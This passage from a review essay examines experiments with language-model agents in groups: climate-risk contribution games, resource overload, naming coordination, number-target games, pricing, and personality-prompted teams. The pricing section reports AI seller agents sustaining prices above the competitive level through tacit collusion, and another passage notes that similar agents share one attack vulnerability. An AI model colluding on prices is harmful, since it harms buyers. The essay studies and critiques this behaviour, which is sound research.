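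This standard is harsh because nobody told the agents that their partners followed a script, and an agent may reasonably contribute for a few rounds to find out how the others behave. That reason does not apply once the pool has reached 120 or can no longer reach it. GPT agents contributed nothing after that point. Claude and Gemini agents wasted about 1 unit per game or less, while Qwen agents wasted 8 to 12 units and Grok agents 11 to 16.

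The title *Cooperation Without Adaptation* is a little too strong, because the models do adapt to their partners, though in different ways. For every model except Grok, the kind of partner explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions, while risk explained at most 5%, even including its interaction with the kind of partner. For an agent that always played the best response, risk would explain half of the variation. Claude, Gemini and GPT agents all contributed 20 or 21 units with fair-share partners, but with generous partners the GPT agents contributed less than a third as much as the Claude agents. Qwen agents contributed most when their partners contributed nothing, which is when contributing is most clearly futile.

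### Two models in one group

The games with two models show what happens when these types meet. We can also use them to compare separate and mixed groups again, this time for an operator who runs equal numbers of agents on two models and could either keep the models separate or put three agents of each in every group. The table gives the share of groups that reached the target, pooled over risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The figures for separate groups average the two models' self-play results.

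| Models | Separate groups | Three agents of each | All mixes from 1:5 to 5:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Gemini | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| Claude and GPT | 89% | 73% | 73% |
| Claude and Qwen | 50% | 77% | 73% |
| Claude and Grok | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini and GPT | 89% | 93% | 91% |
| Gemini and Qwen | 50% | 7% | 9% |
| Gemini and Grok | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT and Qwen | 39% | 3% | 10% |
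| GPT and Grok | 89% | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen and Grok | 50% | 100% | 93% |

Qwen agents do serious harm to groups that contain Gemini or GPT agents, but little harm to groups with Grok agents, which contribute enough to cover the shortfall. At a risk of p = 0.9, mixing Qwen and Grok raises the average expected payoff from 2.4 to 15.9 units per agent, because all-Qwen groups miss the target and all-Grok groups contribute almost everything they have. Mixing Gemini and Qwen at the same risk lowers the average from 11.1 to 3.8.

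One agent is often enough to make a group miss its target. Groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached the target in only 11 of 30 games, and groups of five GPT agents and one Qwen agent in 9 of 30. If everyone has contributed exactly 2 units per round, the pool holds 108 before the last round and the group needs 12 more. In this position, Qwen agents contributed nothing 92% of the time, compared with 0.1% for Gemini agents. Groups of five Claude agents and one Qwen agent, and groups of five Grok agents and one Qwen agent, each reached the target in all 30 games because they had contributed more than they needed and could make up for a missing contribution.

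Huynh and colleagues calculate that if Qwen agents had contributed 2 instead of 0 in the last round, 298 of the 323 failed groups that contained them would have succeeded. They did not rerun the games with this change, so it is unknown whether the other agents would have reacted differently.

A single generous agent can also rescue a group. Five Qwen agents and one Grok agent reached the target in 25 of 30 games. When the Grok agent was replaced by a Claude agent, which contributes only slightly more than the fair share, the group reached the target in 7 of 30.

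Mixed groups of Claude and GPT agents reached the target less often than groups of either model alone, which suggests that generosity can backfire too. The worst mix, one Claude agent with five GPT agents, reached it 53% of the time. The Claude agent's extra contribution probably puts the group ahead of pace, and several GPT agents then skip the last round, each relying on the others to contribute. This explanation fits how agents behave in groups made up only of GPT agents, but Huynh and colleagues did not test it in the mixed groups.

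Agents also took advantage of generous partners. In groups with five Grok agents, the sixth agent contributed 16.1 units if it ran on Claude, 14.6 on Gemini and 10.5 on GPT. The Claude and Gemini agents contributed less mainly because they stopped once the pool reached 120, whereas the GPT agents mostly contributed less before that point. A model's average contribution in self-play is therefore a poor predictor of its contributions in a mixed group.

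### Populations that average 20 or 18

To see what spread does when agents do not react to each other, suppose each agent contributes a fixed total over the ten rounds. If everyone contributes 20, every group of six reaches exactly 120.

Now suppose an operator draws six agents at random from a large population in which half contribute 18 and half contribute 22. The average is still 20. A group with j agents that contribute 22 produces a total of 108 + 4j units, so it needs at least three of them to succeed. Of the 64 equally likely combinations, 20 contain exactly three, 15 contain four, 6 contain five and 1 contains six, so the group succeeds with probability 42/64, or about 66%.

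With a lower average, spread helps instead. If every agent contributes 18, every group raises 108 and fails. If half the agents in the population contribute 14 each and the other half 22, the average is still 18, but a group with j agents of the higher type raises 84 + 8j. The group reaches the target if it has at least five agents of the higher type, which has a probability of 7/64, or about 11%.

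A group's success depends only on its total contribution, and three agents at 18 and three at 22 contribute as much as six agents at 20. Spread changes the success rate here only by changing which groups the operator draws. If the operator assigns three agents of each type to every group, the population of 18s and 22s always succeeds and the population of 14s and 22s always fails, just like the homogeneous populations with the same averages.

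How much agents lose when groups fail depends on the risk. At p = 0.9, agents in the random groups of 18s and 22s keep 13.5 units on average, compared with 20 if everyone contributes 20. At p = 0.1 they keep 19.3, so they lose very little even though groups succeed only somewhat more often than they fail. An operator who cannot control which agents meet could ask everyone to contribute 2 units more. A population of 20s and 24s always reaches the target and keeps 18 units on average, so agents would be better off at p = 0.9 but worse off at p = 0.1.

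### Selection in populations of 6 and 30

Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs from their games to simulate users who copy the models of higher earners, with the same imitation formula as Willis and colleagues. They measured payoffs in the game's units instead of rescaling them to between 0 and 1, so copying depends much more strongly on differences in payoff. A user who earns 3 units less than another copies that user's model 95% of the time. New models arrive so rarely that each one either takes over the population or disappears before the next arrives.

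The table shows which model the population uses most often in the long run, and for what share of the time. Success is the average rate at which groups reach the target in self-play, weighted by how long the population uses each model. If the population used all five models equally often, success would be about 75% at each of these risks.

| Risk | Population of 6: most common model | Success | Population of 30: most common model | Success |
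|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Qwen (89%) | 9% | Qwen (almost 100%) | 0% |
| 0.5 | Qwen (66%) | 28% | Gemini (almost 100%) | 100% |
| 0.9 | Qwen (47%) | 47% | Gemini (almost 100%) | 100% |

In a population of six, all the agents are in one group and face the same pool and the same lottery. Their expected payoffs differ only because their contributions differ, so an agent that contributes less earns more, even if it caused the group to fail. Qwen agents usually contribute less than the others in their group, so users copy them.

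In a population of 30, users can also compare themselves with members of other groups. With one Qwen agent among 29 Gemini agents at p = 0.9, the group containing the Qwen agent usually fails, so the Qwen agent earns 9.5 units on average and the five Gemini agents in its group earn 9.2. But a Gemini agent is grouped with the Qwen agent only 5 times in 29. The rest of the time it plays only with other Gemini agents and earns 20, so its overall average is 18.1. The Qwen agent looks unsuccessful by comparison, and its user is likely to switch to Gemini.

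This can happen even when the population is only slightly larger than the group. With seven agents, a Gemini agent avoids the Qwen agent one time in six, which is enough to raise its average to 11.0. Huynh and colleagues found that Gemini becomes the favoured model from a population of seven at p = 0.9 and from eight at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1, a group that misses the target loses only a tenth of its savings on average, so agents that contribute less do better even in the larger population. Users still end up with only 19.5 units each, compared with an average of 36 if nobody contributed.

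Willis and colleagues found that cooperation did worse in larger groups. They increased group size within a population of 512, whereas Huynh and colleagues kept groups at six and increased the population. Both results fit the idea that imitation favours cooperation when users can see successful groups next to failing ones.

The favoured model also depends on which others are available. Without Qwen, GPT is the most common model in the population of six at all three risk levels. Without Gemini, GPT takes over the population of 30 at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. If users respond only weakly to payoffs, no model dominates the population of six, and the most common one accounts for at most 34% of the time.

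### Prompt wording, ten games and expected payoffs

The standard prompt calls the pool a "climate account", tells agents that the group "must" reach the target, and mentions the equal split twice. When Huynh and colleagues removed the two mentions of the split, the average Qwen contribution rose from 18.4 units to 34.7 at risks of 0.1 and 0.9, and every Qwen group reached the target. One rewording that kept all the rules reduced the average Grok contribution from 35.1 to 20.6. A Qwen agent's tendency to make groups miss the target, and a Grok agent's tendency to help groups reach it that would otherwise miss it, therefore depend on both the model and the prompt. All the mixed groups used the standard prompt, so the results for pairs, and the selection results based on them, could change with the wording.

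When the prompt said that only the agent's own cash mattered, Claude and Gemini agents contributed almost nothing at p = 0 but contributed the fair share at p = 0.1. With this prompt, only GPT agents moved towards the best group outcome, averaging 7.7 units at p = 0.1 and 20.1 at p = 0.9.

A model's behaviour in this game may not carry over to other games. In a group game in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Grok agents cooperated 4.5% of the time when they could not communicate and 95% when they could. Models also sometimes respond to the stakes. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, found that three older models cooperated more in a public goods game as the multiplier on contributions rose.

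Ten games per condition leave a lot of room for chance. A model that succeeds in all ten could still fail about a quarter of the time in the long run. The success rates for pairs are more reliable because they combine 30 to 150 games, and combining risk levels matters little when the models barely respond to risk. But within each condition, each model's agents always had the same positions, so position might have affected the results for particular mixes.

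All the payoffs are expected payoffs, which average over the lottery instead of using its actual outcome. Using actual outcomes would have distorted the results, because the researchers used the same ten random draws in every condition and those draws happened to be unlucky. In self-play, 96 of the 143 groups that missed the target lost everything, compared with about 69 expected from the risk levels.

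But expected payoffs leave out attitudes to risk. At p = 0.1, an agent in a group where nobody contributes has an expected payoff of 36 units and a one in ten chance of ending with nothing. A cautious user might prefer 20 units for certain. Using the utility function w^(1−γ)/(1−γ) for final cash w, where a higher γ means a stronger dislike of risk, Huynh and colleagues calculate that the user prefers the certain 20 units if γ is at least 0.85. Contributing the fair share at low risk is therefore not necessarily a mistake, but no dislike of risk can justify contributing at p = 0 or after the outcome is certain.

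Expected payoffs also don't show that all six agents lose together. If a group fails at p = 0.1, each of six separate users has a 10% chance of losing their own savings, while a company that runs all six agents has a 10% chance of losing everything the group has left.

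## When agents need to act differently: limited capacity, divergence and pricing

In the shared-risk game, groups did well when every agent contributed 2 units per round. But acting alike causes problems when agents compete for a resource that only some of them can use at once. Suppose three agents share a battery that can supply one unit of power per round. If two or more request power in the same round, the battery overloads and no agent gets any.

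The table compares four ways the agents could behave. In all four, each round has one request on average, or a third of a request per agent.

| Behaviour | Overloaded | Unused | Exactly one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent requests at random, independently, a third of the time | 7/27 (26%) | 8/27 (30%) | 12/27 (44%) |
| All three request together in a third of rounds | 1/3 | 2/3 | never |
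| One agent always requests, two never do | never | never | always |
| The agents take turns | never | never | always |

Synchronised agents overload the battery somewhat more often than independent ones, and they never get any use out of it. If one agent always uses the battery and the other two never do, the battery is fully used, but the arrangement is unfair to the two who abstain. Taking turns is just as efficient and also fair, but the agents need some way to settle the order.

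Only the arrangement with a constant user is a mixed population. In the other three, every agent requests the unit a third of the time, so they have the same composition as well as the same average. They differ in how the agents' actions are correlated. If N agents each make a request with probability p, and each pair of agents has correlation ρ, the variance of total demand is

N·p(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)ρ].

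For the three agents, this is 2/3 if they act independently, 2 if they are synchronised (ρ = 1) and 0 if they take turns (ρ = −1/2).

Correlation can also make overloads less common. If each agent requests the unit 60% of the time, synchronised agents overload the battery in 60% of rounds, compared with 65% for independent agents. Once agents request the unit too often, how often they request it matters more than whether they act together.

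Agents that learn from experience may not discover the efficient arrangements. Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, in *The Symmetry Trap*, study games in which players do best by choosing different actions. They prove that learners with identical starting parameters stay identical and end up randomising in the same way, often with worse results than if they had specialised. Differences between the learners prevent this only if they exceed a threshold.

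### Personas and overload

Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had language models play the battery game, a version of the El Farol bar problem, in which people want to go to a bar only if it will not be too crowded. The researchers ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds, with three or four agents and one or two units of capacity. Agents knew the number of agents and the capacity, and saw the total demand in recent rounds, but could not communicate. Each had one of six persona prompts: neutral, risk-averse, contrarian, trend-follower, optimist or pessimist.

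Four of the personas also appeared in homogeneous groups of three agents with one unit of capacity. The last column of the table gives the request rate p at which three independent agents would overload the system as often as each group did, calculated from the overload probability 3p² − 2p³.

| Persona of all three agents | Rounds overloaded | Equivalent request rate |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 25% | 33% |
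| Contrarian | 70% | 64% |
| Trend-follower | 81% | 72% |
| Optimist | 89% | 79% |

The language models in Mori and Johnson's study seem to have overloaded the system because most of the personas led agents to make too many requests. Mori and Johnson suggest instead that the models reason alike and therefore act together, but the agents' actions showed little correlation. On the paper's measure of how varied those actions were, three uncorrelated agents score 3 and three identical ones score 1. The persona groups scored between 2.88 and 2.98, higher than a control group that flipped coins (2.80). The researchers also flipped some agents' actions at random, which may have hidden some correlation.

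The scoring may also have encouraged overloads. An agent gained a point if it made a request when demand was within capacity or held back when demand was too high, and lost a point otherwise. With three agents and one unit, one agent gains a point and two lose one whether there is one request or two, so the group gains nothing by avoiding the second request. The random policy with the highest expected score is to request half the time, which causes an overload in 50% of rounds, and three of the four personas caused overloads more often than that.

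These groups differ in average demand, so comparing them cannot show the effect of composition. Mori and Johnson also ran groups with mixed personas but report no separate overload rates for them. All the homogeneous groups used larger models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and smaller models might respond differently to the same personas.

In games with four agents and two units, larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% for independent agents that request a unit half the time. Mori and Johnson caution that personas and the method of adding randomness may also have differed between these runs, so model size may not explain the gap. Results from groups of three or four are also weak evidence about infrastructure shared by hundreds of agents.

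### Clusters or tribes

The claim in the paper's subtitle that "tribalism" emerges among the agents is based on a statistical analysis that sorted all 154 agents into three clusters.

| Cluster | Share of agents | Request rate | Rounds in which the agent joined an overload | Longest wait for a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 48.1% | 85% | 74% | 35 rounds |
| Aggressive | 27.3% | 59% | 21% | 11 rounds |
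| Conservative | 24.7% | 20% | 18% | 74 rounds |

The data do not support calling the clusters tribes. Members of a tribe recognise each other and act together, but these agents did not know who the others were, and most members of a cluster never played in the same game. The clustering method also divides any data into as many clusters as the researcher requests, and these three were only moderately separated.

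The clusters are better described as archetypes, and they partly reflect the prompts. The Conservative cluster contained 58% of the risk-averse agents, while the Opportunistic cluster contained 73% of the optimists and 74% of the trend-followers. The clusters also reflect the conditions of each run, since an agent can wait longer for a unit in a game of 100 rounds than in one of 30.

Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. With four agents and two units, an overload requires at least three requests, so if 72.5% of rounds are overloaded, the average agent must join an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet the analysis places 19 of the 20 agents from the four-agent runs with larger models in the Aggressive cluster, whose members joined an overload in only 21% of rounds on average.

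### Naming the same city or a different one

Asking agents the same open question tests more directly whether they act alike. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and 301 people to name something on each of 12 topics, such as a city, a colour or a month. In the picking treatment, any valid answer was accepted. In the coordination treatment, participants succeeded if they gave the same answer as an unknown partner, and in the divergence treatment, they succeeded if they gave a different one. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer.

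| Pair | Picking | Coordination | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

The models often gave the same answer even when they had no reason to. They responded to the incentives in the right direction and coordinated far better than people, but they were worse than people at avoiding each other's answers. In their written reasoning, the models usually recognised that an obscure answer would be safer, but copies of the same model often chose the same one. In the divergence treatment, the rate at which copies gave matching answers ranged from 11% for DeepSeek-R1 to 93% for Gemma 3 27B, which hardly responded to the instruction to differ.

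These pairs allow a comparison between separate and mixed groups. Suppose one model gives answer r with probability p_r and another gives it with probability q_r. Two copies of the first agree with probability Σp_r², two copies of the second with probability Σq_r², and one of each with probability Σp_r·q_r. The average of the two same-model rates exceeds the mixed rate by

½ Σ(p_r − q_r)²,

which is never negative. An operator with equal numbers of agents on two models will therefore get fewer matching answers from mixed pairs than from same-model pairs, unless the models' answers are distributed identically. This helps when agents need to differ and hurts when they need to match. It assumes that agents answer independently and respond in the same way whichever model their partner runs on.

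As with the randomly drawn threshold groups, a mixed population has no advantage here over a homogeneous one with the same average unless somebody arranges the pairs. If half the agents always name Paris and half always name Tokyo, random pairs agree half the time, just as they would if every agent chose between the two cities at random.

Copies of the same model can diverge more when they are given different instructions. When Ballestero and colleagues asked models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, two copies of the same model agreed 12% of the time. When one copy followed this procedure and the other had only the ordinary instruction to diverge, they agreed 4% of the time, about as often as people. The two randomising copies agreed more often because models are poor at choosing uniformly and tend to favour the same items on their lists.

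Giving each agent a persona, with the gender, age, occupation, ethnicity and education of one of 50 human participants, moved the models somewhat closer to human behaviour. But copies of a model still gave matching answers in the divergence treatment much more often than people did. Across all pairs of models, the personas made coordination worse without improving divergence.

### Correcting a shared error

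Agents in the naming experiment had only one attempt. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) uses a game in which groups of 2 to 17 players have 15 rounds to correct their mistakes. Each player privately chooses a number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, everyone learns whether the total was too high or too low (directional feedback), and in some games also by how much (numerical feedback).

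If three agents learn that their total is 30 too low and each adds 30, the new total is 60 too high. If they all correct the full error again, the total is 120 too low. They could each add 10 instead, but splitting the error equally works only if all three do it and the error is divisible by three. Three agents that always choose the same whole number can only produce multiples of three, so they miss two out of three possible targets however long they play.

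People partly avoid the problem by leaving the corrections to others. In groups of 10 to 17 with numerical feedback, 19% of people kept the same number for a whole game, but no language-model agent ever did. The models also corrected too strongly. For each unit of error, human groups changed their total by an average of 0.77 units, and model groups by 1.39.

The table gives the percentage of games that groups solved. The same-model columns average the results of DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3, with a plain prompt and with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. The mixed groups combined these three models in nearly equal numbers, except that pairs contained only two of them.

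| Players | Feedback | People | Same model, plain prompt | Same model, step by step | Mixed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | numerical | 98% | 58% | 74% | 14% |
| 2–3 | directional | 86% | 77% | 95% | 80% |
| 4–7 | numerical | 64% | 27% | 32% | 0% |
| 4–7 | directional | 48% | 55% | 77% | 60% |
| 10–17 | numerical | 50% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| 10–17 | directional | 35% | 27% | 23% | 20% |

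The same three models appear in both arrangements, so the comparison nearly isolates the effect of grouping. With numerical feedback, mixed groups did far worse than same-model groups. With directional feedback, they did about as well as same-model groups with the plain prompt, and worse than most same-model groups that reasoned step by step. Maini and colleagues conclude that agents have to use their differences to take on complementary roles, which the mixed groups did not do.

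Similarity may have helped with numerical feedback because copies of a model can split an error evenly if each assumes that the others will do the same. Gemini groups of four to seven solved 7 of their 25 numerical games with the plain prompt, all in exactly two rounds. This would happen if every agent corrected an equal share of the error and the error divided evenly. A partner from another model that corrected by a different amount would make the total wrong. Maini and colleagues did not test this explanation.

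A homogeneous group can also break its symmetry by chance. The researchers trained a Qwen model to repeat its previous number more often, taking it from almost never doing so to almost always doing so. Groups of agents from intermediate stages of training often solved the most games, presumably because only some of the agents changed their numbers in any one round.

### One shared weakness

*The Clone Game* shows that a population of similar agents can achieve the highest possible welfare while every agent is exposed to the same attack. In its example, no agent could gain by changing its action, and none has any regret, meaning that it could not have earned more by repeating any single action throughout the period. Standard performance tests would therefore not reveal this shared vulnerability.

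Suppose agents can use any of ten tools, each with a different weakness, and an attacker chooses one weakness at random. If all the agents use the same tool, there is a 10% chance that the attacker compromises all of them. If a tenth of the agents use each tool, the attacker always compromises 10% of them. The expected loss is the same, but only the uniform population can lose every agent at once. An attacker who can first find out what works on one agent will also do far more damage to the uniform population.

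*The Clone Game* proposes a learning rule that gives agents a bonus for choosing rare actions. In six simple games, the rule reduced the average success rate of attacks from 61% to 47% and kept 94% of the welfare that a standard learning rule achieved. These figures rest on the assumption that each attack exploits a particular action. Agents running on the same model could act differently and still be vulnerable to the same malicious message, just as copies of a model can make the same errors when they work as a team.

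### Sellers who keep prices high

In the examples so far, acting alike harms the agents or their users. When agents set prices, coordination benefits the sellers and harms the buyers. Two sellers can keep prices high without an explicit agreement if each expects that undercutting the other would start a price war.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) model two sellers with the same costs. Both charge a high price until one undercuts the other, and then both charge the competitive price forever. A seller's patience, δ, is how much it values a unit of profit in the next period compared with a unit now.

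Suppose each seller earns 10 per period at the high price, 6 at the competitive price, and 12 in a period when it undercuts the other. Keeping the high price is worth 10/(1 − δ), while undercutting is worth 12 + 6δ/(1 − δ), so a seller keeps the high price only if δ is at least 1/3. In general, the threshold is

(undercutting profit − high-price profit) / (undercutting profit − competitive profit),

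and both sellers must reach it.

In the example, two sellers who both have δ = 0.5 can keep prices high, but a seller at 0.9 and one at 0.1 cannot, although their average is the same. With the average held fixed, a difference in patience within a single pair can only weaken collusion, because collusion depends on the less patient seller. In a population of sellers paired at random, differences in patience can make collusion more common. If every seller has δ = 0.3, no pair can collude. If half have 0.5 and half have 0.1, the average is still 0.3, but a quarter of the pairs consist of two sellers at 0.5 and can collude.

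Unequal access to data has a similar effect in the model. If a rival detects undercutting only with probability ρ, the threshold in the example becomes 2/(2 + 4ρ). It rises from 1/3 to 1/2 if the rival misses half of all cases, and collusion is impossible if the rival never detects it.

Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions with AI agents that set prices for up to 1,000 periods. The agents ran on an open DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. They saw their own past prices, sales and profits, and usually their rivals' prices, but did not know the demand formula. The prompt gave each agent a δ of 0.95 (patient) or 0 (myopic). With two sellers, the competitive price was $1.47 and the price that would maximise joint profit was about $1.92. The researchers ran each condition ten times.

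| Pair | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two myopic agents | $1.47 | about 0% |
| One patient, one myopic | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient, only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Two patient, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |

Keppo and colleagues attribute the fall from 22% to 10% to heterogeneity, but replacing a patient agent with a myopic one also halves the pair's average patience. In a market with equal numbers of both types, pairs of the same type would charge 11% above the competitive price on average, and mixed pairs 10%. The difference is about two cents, barely distinguishable from chance. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from lower average patience. A direct test would pair two agents that each have a δ of 0.475, but none of the main conditions do this.

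The model also predicts that a pair with one myopic seller cannot collude, yet the mixed pairs stayed well above the competitive price. Part of this gap can arise without collusion, because a seller whose rival charges a high price can raise its own price and lose fewer customers. In one run that the paper describes in detail, the patient agent charged about $1.65. Under the experiment's demand formula, a myopic seller facing that price would earn the most by charging about $1.55, but the myopic agent charged $1.60.

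The data-access result has the same limitation, because hiding the rival's prices from one agent lowers average access as well as making it unequal. There was no condition in which both agents lacked the data.

Some differences between agents do little to weaken collusion. When a patient agent on the 32-billion-parameter model faced one on a 14-billion-parameter model, prices took more than twice as long to settle but ended almost as high, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program, which learns the value of each price by trial and error, had a much larger effect. These pairs did not settle within 1,000 periods, and their prices ended 8% above the competitive level if the program kept learning and 2% above if it did not.

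Jo, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing*, model firms that use algorithms to set personalised prices. In this setting, consumers are worse off when the firms' predictions are more correlated. Predictions can be correlated simply because firms train on similar data or start from the same model.

Keppo and colleagues suggest that merger reviews should consider whether a merger would make sellers' pricing objectives more alike. Their results give only limited support for this, because the objectives themselves seem to matter more than whether they match. The two myopic agents had identical objectives, yet they charged the lowest prices of any pair.

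## Teams mixed by personality prompt or by model

In the pricing experiments, pairing a larger model with a smaller one barely changed prices, while giving two copies of the same model different objectives changed them a lot. A team's nominal diversity is the differences its operator assigned, such as two models or five personas. Its behavioural diversity is how differently its agents act in the same situation. A team can have high nominal diversity but little behavioural diversity, as in the naming experiment, where copies of one model given different personas still gave matching answers much more often than people did.

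Behavioural diversity may also have no effect on a team's work. For example, a team may write the same program whether an agent insults its teammates or praises them.

### Disagreeable teams

Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, looked for effects of personality prompts on both the teams' conversation and their work. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3.1, all from 2024 or 2025. Their prompts drew on seven pairs of adjectives that psychologists use to measure agreeableness. The disagreeable version begins "You are very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish", and the agreeable version uses the opposite adjectives.

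Teams of three wrote computer games, teams of five developed research ideas, and pairs bargained over the price of a product. In the first two tasks, a language model judged how many milestones each team completed. Bargaining was measured by the share of negotiations that ended in a deal. All members of a team had the same persona, so these experiments compare homogeneous teams that differ in average agreeableness.

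The disagreeable prompt greatly changed the agents' messages. In coding, the share of GPT-4o's contributions that acknowledged a teammate's work fell from 56% to 7%, while disagreements rose from 0% to 45%. Hostile language appeared in 43% of the Claude agents' message segments, up from 12%. DeepSeek agents seldom disagreed openly, but they made suggestions without acknowledging anyone else's.

The table shows how the work turned out. The last column gives the results for a milder prompt, which describes the agent as "direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus" and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy.

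| Task | Model | No persona | Disagreeable | Milder wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding milestones | GPT-4o | 11.1 | 9.5 | 10.6 |
| | Grok-3 | 14.2 | 10.9 | 11.9 |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Research milestones | GPT-4o | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 |
| | Grok-3 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 |
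| Deals reached | GPT-4o | 37% | 1% | 16% |
| | DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 0% | 7% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 10% |

Grok agents never reached a deal under any prompt, so the table omits them from the bargaining results. Some baselines elsewhere in the paper differ from those in the table, with DeepSeek completing 10.7 coding milestones without a persona and Claude reaching a deal 40% of the time.

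Keluskar and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to what the agents produce. Coding agents write and revise a shared file through fixed commands, and the programming language and the task's specification limit what can go into it, no matter how rude their messages are. In open-ended research, the discussion is the product. If agents don't acknowledge each other's proposals, the team rarely settles on one and develops it.

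Bargaining agents also use fixed commands, but a deal requires one of them to accept an offer, and the persona directly affects that decision. Disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved away from their opening offer in 90% of negotiations, almost as often as agents without a persona (95%), but hardly ever accepted. The agreeable persona raised the share of deals to 71% for GPT-4o and 60% for Claude. The same disagreeable prompt led Claude agents to produce insults in coding without reaching fewer milestones, but in bargaining it stopped them from making any deals.

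The contrast between coding and research is convincing only for GPT-4o, whose milestones fell by 14% in coding and 66% in research. Grok's fell by 23% and 30%, and Claude's did not fall in either. With only five coding tasks, the experiment could also have missed real harm to coding. For GPT-4o, the 95% confidence interval for the change in coding milestones runs from a small improvement to a fall of about 1.5 standard deviations.

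The code-quality scores are inconclusive. The judge gave GPT-4o's code 1 out of 5 even without a persona, so adding one could not lower the score. Most teams scored only about 2 out of 5 for whether their code would run, so it is doubtful that the need for working code kept them focused on the task.

Part of the harm came from the hostile adjectives. With milder wording, GPT-4o recovered most of its lost research milestones, but Grok and DeepSeek recovered very few. Grok's research milestones still fell by more than a quarter under the milder prompt, even though its mix of questions, suggestions and acknowledgements in coding was almost the same as without a persona. Either its messages changed more in research than in coding, or the prompt harmed the work in some other way.

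### One disagreeable member

The study's only mixed teams were in a pilot experiment, which put one disagreeable agent in a team whose other members had no persona. The researchers tried the disagreeable agent in the first, second and third positions. In coding, the first agent writes the code, the second revises it and the third optimises it.

| Task and model | None disagreeable | First only | Second only | Third only | All disagreeable |
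|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, GPT-4o | 11.1 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Coding, Grok-3 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 10.9 |
| Coding, DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.1 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 10.1 | 8.8 |
| Research, GPT-4o | 10.5 | 9.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 3.5 |
| Research, Grok-3 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
| Research, DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.8 | 6.1 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

The three middle columns compare teams with the same composition and the same average agreeableness. A GPT-4o research team completed 9.7 milestones when the disagreeable agent was in first position and 4.2 when it was in second. When agents have different jobs, knowing the types in a team may not be enough to predict its performance, because it also matters which agent does which job.

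If harm were proportional to the share of disagreeable agents, one disagreeable agent would cause a fifth of the loss caused by five in a team of five, and a third of the loss caused by three in a team of three. Averaged over the three positions, the actual loss was larger in all six rows. Grok research teams with one disagreeable member completed 13.2 milestones, but would have completed 16.0 if harm were proportional. In coding, teams with one disagreeable member did worse on average than teams in which everyone was disagreeable for both Grok (9.0 against 10.9) and DeepSeek (8.2 against 8.8), even though the mixed teams were more agreeable on average.

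This resembles a pattern in human teams. Keluskar and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which a team's performance depended on its least agreeable member, and teams whose members varied more in agreeableness did worse. But the pilot is weak evidence because the paper gives no confidence intervals for these results, and some of the large swings between positions could be due to chance. The paper also leaves out the fourth and fifth positions in the research teams.

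Keluskar and colleagues recommend using a disagreeable agent only as a critic in the lead position, and say that a team arranged this way can match or slightly outperform one without a disagreeable agent. The table supports only part of this. Disagreeable agents did the least damage in the lead position in four of the six rows, but no team with a disagreeable leader did better than the team without a disagreeable member.

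A same-average comparison would compare a team of one very disagreeable agent and four ordinary ones with a team of five mildly disagreeable agents. The researchers could have built such teams, since the prompts have nine levels of intensity, but they used only two levels in the main experiments. They also did not mix personas in bargaining, where the result is hard to predict. Only one side has to accept an offer, so an agreeable buyer might still make a deal with a disagreeable seller.

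### Personas built from values

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Dynamics of Multi-Agent LLM Communities Driven by Value Diversity*, gave agents values rather than styles of behavior. They used Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, which sorts ten basic human values, such as benevolence, power and tradition, into four broad categories. Each agent got its values from a model-written story about people facing ethical dilemmas. All agents ran on Llama 3.1 70B. Groups of 4, 10 or 30 talked freely for 25 rounds, and then each agent proposed two rules for the community.

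In each homogeneous group, all the agents had values from one of four categories, while balanced groups included all four. Four homogeneous groups, one for each category, together contain roughly the same mix of agents as a balanced group, so this resembles the earlier comparisons of separate and mixed groups. Balanced groups scored higher than any homogeneous group on a composite measure that included conversation depth and rule quality. Groups without assigned values scored lowest. Huang and colleagues report this ranking without scores or significance tests, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

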